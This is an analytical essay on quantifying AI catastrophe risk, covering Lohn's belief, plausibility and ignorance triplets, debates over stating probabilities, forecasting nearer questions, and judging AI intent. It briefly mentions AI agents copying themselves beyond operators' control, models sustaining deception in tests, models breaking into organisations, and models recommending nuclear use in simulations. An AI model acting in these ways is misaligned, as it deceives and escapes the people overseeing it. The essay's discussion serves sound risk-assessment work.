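If nobody can check a probability, an analyst can at least say how much evidence it rests on. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes a way to quantify this. He criticizes asking experts for a "p(doom)", their probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, because that single figure mixes randomness, such as not knowing how a die will land, with ignorance, such as not knowing what is on its faces. For AI, he thinks ignorance is by far the larger part.

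Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. Lohn asks three questions about the next roll:

- How strongly does the evidence support a star? You know of one star among six sides, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this belief.
- Could a star come up? Only the two blank sides are ruled out, so the answer is 4/6. This is plausibility.
- How likely is a star? One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3.

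An expert can express all this as a triplet: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, adding up to one. For the die this is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is one minus the second. Lohn calculates probability by leaving ignorance out:

probability = certainty for ÷ (certainty for + certainty against) = (1/6) ÷ (3/6) = 1/3

Two experts can then give the same probability and mean very different things.

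| Certainty for, certainty against, ignorance | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

If one expert gives a well-supported estimate of 25% and another gives the same figure while knowing almost nothing, a minister who hears only "25%" from each can't tell which estimate is well supported.

The triplets can also show what a disagreement is about. Lohn gives the example of a study in which a sceptical group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Both groups could have the same belief, 0.05%, and disagree only because the sceptics had strong evidence against a catastrophe and the concerned group had hardly any. This is only a possibility, because the experts in the study never answered the extra questions. Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that their beliefs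 differed too.

The formula for probability is a weak point in the method. The answer of 1/3 assumes that the hidden sides of the die resemble the visible ones. Someone who thinks each hidden side is as likely as not to have a star would get (1 + 1.5) ÷ 6, or 42%. The same even-odds assumption raises the probability from 25% to 50% for the expert who knows almost nothing. An expert who knows nothing has a triplet of [0, 0, 1], and the formula then divides zero by zero.

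Combining experts' estimates adds another problem. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The combined figure depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent and on which of two standard combination rules the analyst uses.

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Combining rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
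| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4% | 4% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but people who study AI risk mostly read the same papers. Lohn offers another method for that case, which gives a result between the two experts' figures. Lohn also acknowledges that the choice of method can produce strange and varied results.

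Belief and plausibility can't be scored any better than p(doom) can. Lohn acknowledges this and argues that their purpose is to help people think and communicate more clearly about risk. Officials should keep asking for a probability and add two questions: how strong is the evidence that the event will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

### Likelihood, confidence and ignorance

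Intelligence agencies already require analysts to state their confidence separately from the likelihood. Lohn's ignorance figure serves much the same purpose as "low confidence", but it is a number and comes with separate figures for the evidence on each side. An agency's rating of "low", "moderate" or "high" instead covers everything from the number of sources to the strength of the argument.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, think those levels are too vague to guide decisions. They split confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ, and how much new information might change the estimate. In their experiments, national security officials considered all three when judging risky decisions. A triplet captures the reliability of the evidence fairly well, but it doesn't show whether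 another six months of research would change the answer, which is often what a minister most needs to know.

Their example of why evidence matters is the Syrian site al-Kibar. In 2007 CIA director Michael Hayden told President Bush that the site was surely part of a nuclear weapons programme, but that he had low confidence because analysts could not find the programme's other parts. Bush's policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, and he decided not to strike. A triplet such as [0.20, 0.01, 0.79] would express the same briefing, with a probability of 95% and a belief of only 20%.

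### The case for always stating a probability

Those who defend plain probabilities reply that nobody can choose a policy without judging its chances. In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) argues that anyone who supports a policy must think its chances are good enough to justify its costs. Some officials deny that anyone can estimate such chances. James Mattis, later the US defence secretary, wrote that it is "not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome" of military action. Friedman answers that, taken literally, this would mean no plan could be more likely to succeed than another, and debating them would be pointless.

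The same argument applies to AI. Suppose a safeguard would certainly prevent a catastrophe and cost 3% as much. A minister who turns it down because "nobody can put a number on this" is acting as if the probability of the catastrophe were below 3%. Writing the figure down lets other people challenge it.

Stating a range doesn't avoid the problem either. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, describe two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60% chance of red. Likewise, a decision-maker who hears "between 40% and 80%" and has no reason to favour either end should act as though the probability were 60%.

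Friedman and Zeckhauser apply this to the bin Laden raid. The estimates Obama heard included 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, which average 69%, yet he called the odds 50-50. They think he gave the low estimates too much weight. In *The Point Of Probabilities*, the economist John Kay argues that Obama was accepting that he had to decide without knowing, rather than stating a probability of one half. Both readings fit the words, and Kay's sounds closer to how people talk. But Obama still had to decide whether to order the raid, and Friedman's argument is about that choice.

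The urn example works less well for AI catastrophe. The sceptical and concerned groups' figures of 0.1% and 25% have a simple average of 12.6%. The geometric mean of their odds, the method Good Judgment relied on, gives 1.8% with equal weights. A range may always imply a single figure, but here that figure changes sevenfold with the method of averaging, and no record of outcomes can show which method is right.

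Purdue, reviewing Friedman's *War and Chance* in Times Higher Education, objected that nobody can put a probability on a threat they haven't thought of. An analyst can, however, give a probability that something outside the listed threats will happen, as the NCSC did in effect when it wrote that technical surprise was likely. Heard (2019), a CIA officer reviewing the same book under a pen name, praised its rigour but thought it naive about policymaking, where politics and past commitments matter as much as estimates.

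Friedman is right that a choice implies a probability, and that an agency that refuses to give one leaves the minister to guess. But giving a probability doesn't make it accurate. The evidence in *War and Chance* that people can estimate probabilities precisely comes from geopolitical questions with known answers, so it can't show that anyone can do the same for human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor call such figures "feelings dressed up as numbers". They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, which a forecaster's hunch does not provide.

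That argument is strongest for coercive measures. Bush made a similar distinction over al-Kibar, where a high probability was not enough to justify bombing. A government might reasonably fund safety research because of a 2% risk based on thin evidence, and still want much better evidence before banning a model's release. So an assessment of AI catastrophe should include both a probability, which the people who set budgets will need, and a statement of how little evidence supports it.

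### Scoring nearer questions

Forecasters can get some feedback by finding a nearer, resolvable question whose answer should change the distant estimate. Suppose the distant question is whether people will lose control of an AI system by 2040 with catastrophic results. A nearer one might be whether, by the end of 2027, a developer or a government body will confirm that an AI agent in ordinary use copied itself to a computer its operators did not control. Two invented forecasters answer both:

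| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the nearer event | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 4% | 40% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.5% | 5% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 1.55% | 15.5% |

Each overall figure is a weighted average of the two cases, so A's is 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 1.55%. The exercise is useful because both forecasters have committed in advance. If the event happens, A must move to 4% and B to 40%, and neither can explain it away.

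But A and B will get the same Brier score on the nearer question, whatever happens, although their estimates of catastrophe differ tenfold. The score tests the 30%, but not the assumed link between a self-copying agent and loss of control. If that link is wrong, even a perfect record on such questions would not improve the distant estimate. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts this with Covid-19, when epidemiologists fed early data on hospital admissions into models of how many infected people would die, then compared the models' predictions with actual deaths. For AI, nobody has a tested model that leads from laboratory findings to extinction.

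The existing evidence about such links isn't encouraging. Short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to views on long-term risk, and AI's early success on the virology test did not carry over to novices' laboratory work.

Adding intermediate steps shortens each link. Engineers assess nuclear power stations this way, combining recorded failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts into the probability of a damaged core. Even with such data, errors in the estimates multiply. If a catastrophe needs four steps and each has a 30% chance once the previous one has happened, the overall chance is 0.8%. If the true figure for each step is 40%, the overall chance is 2.6%, about three times as high. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system can't easily be divided into parts with known failure rates, and that it may fail in ways nobody included in the analysis.

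### Capability and intent

Analysts usually judge a threat from a state or an armed group by what it can do and what it wants to do, so they count missiles and try to learn a leader's plans. The threat is small if the state or group lacks either weapons or hostile aims.

This works well enough when people use AI to do harm. In the spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the group had the intent and Claude supplied much of the capability. But it works badly when an AI system causes the harm itself. No attacker was directing the models that broke into real organisations during the security tests of 2026. An analyst looking for a hostile plan would have found none, and might have rated the threat as low.

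*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) deals with this by classifying risks on several dimensions, including intent, competence and whether a human or an AI causes the harm, so an accident caused by a capable system counts as a risk in its own right. This is a better starting point than the old pair, but the analyst must still judge what an AI system will tend to do.

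Judging an AI model's intent is difficult for reasons that don't apply to a foreign leader. Wisakanto and colleagues describe AI models' decision-making as opaque, produced by training rather than design, and liable to change with further training or a new release. Intent may also be the wrong word. A model can behave harmlessly with one set of instructions and harmfully with another, and evaluators can measure how often it does each without settling whether it "wants" anything.

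Testers can run the same model through the same situation as often as they like, which gives the analyst an advantage over one assessing a president. Lohn mentions one experiment in which models kept up a deception 85% of the time, and another in which they recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Running the hundred trials needed to tell a 1% tendency from a 5% one might take an afternoon.

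But the result applies only to the test. Lohn points out that, despite the nuclear simulations, experts still don't know how a real crisis would unfold or how far people would defer to the machine. Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and at that rate a model used ten million times a day would misbehave 30,000 times a day. Those failures might also happen all at once, because every copy of the model shares the same flaws. When the developer releases a new version, testers have to start the trials again from zero.
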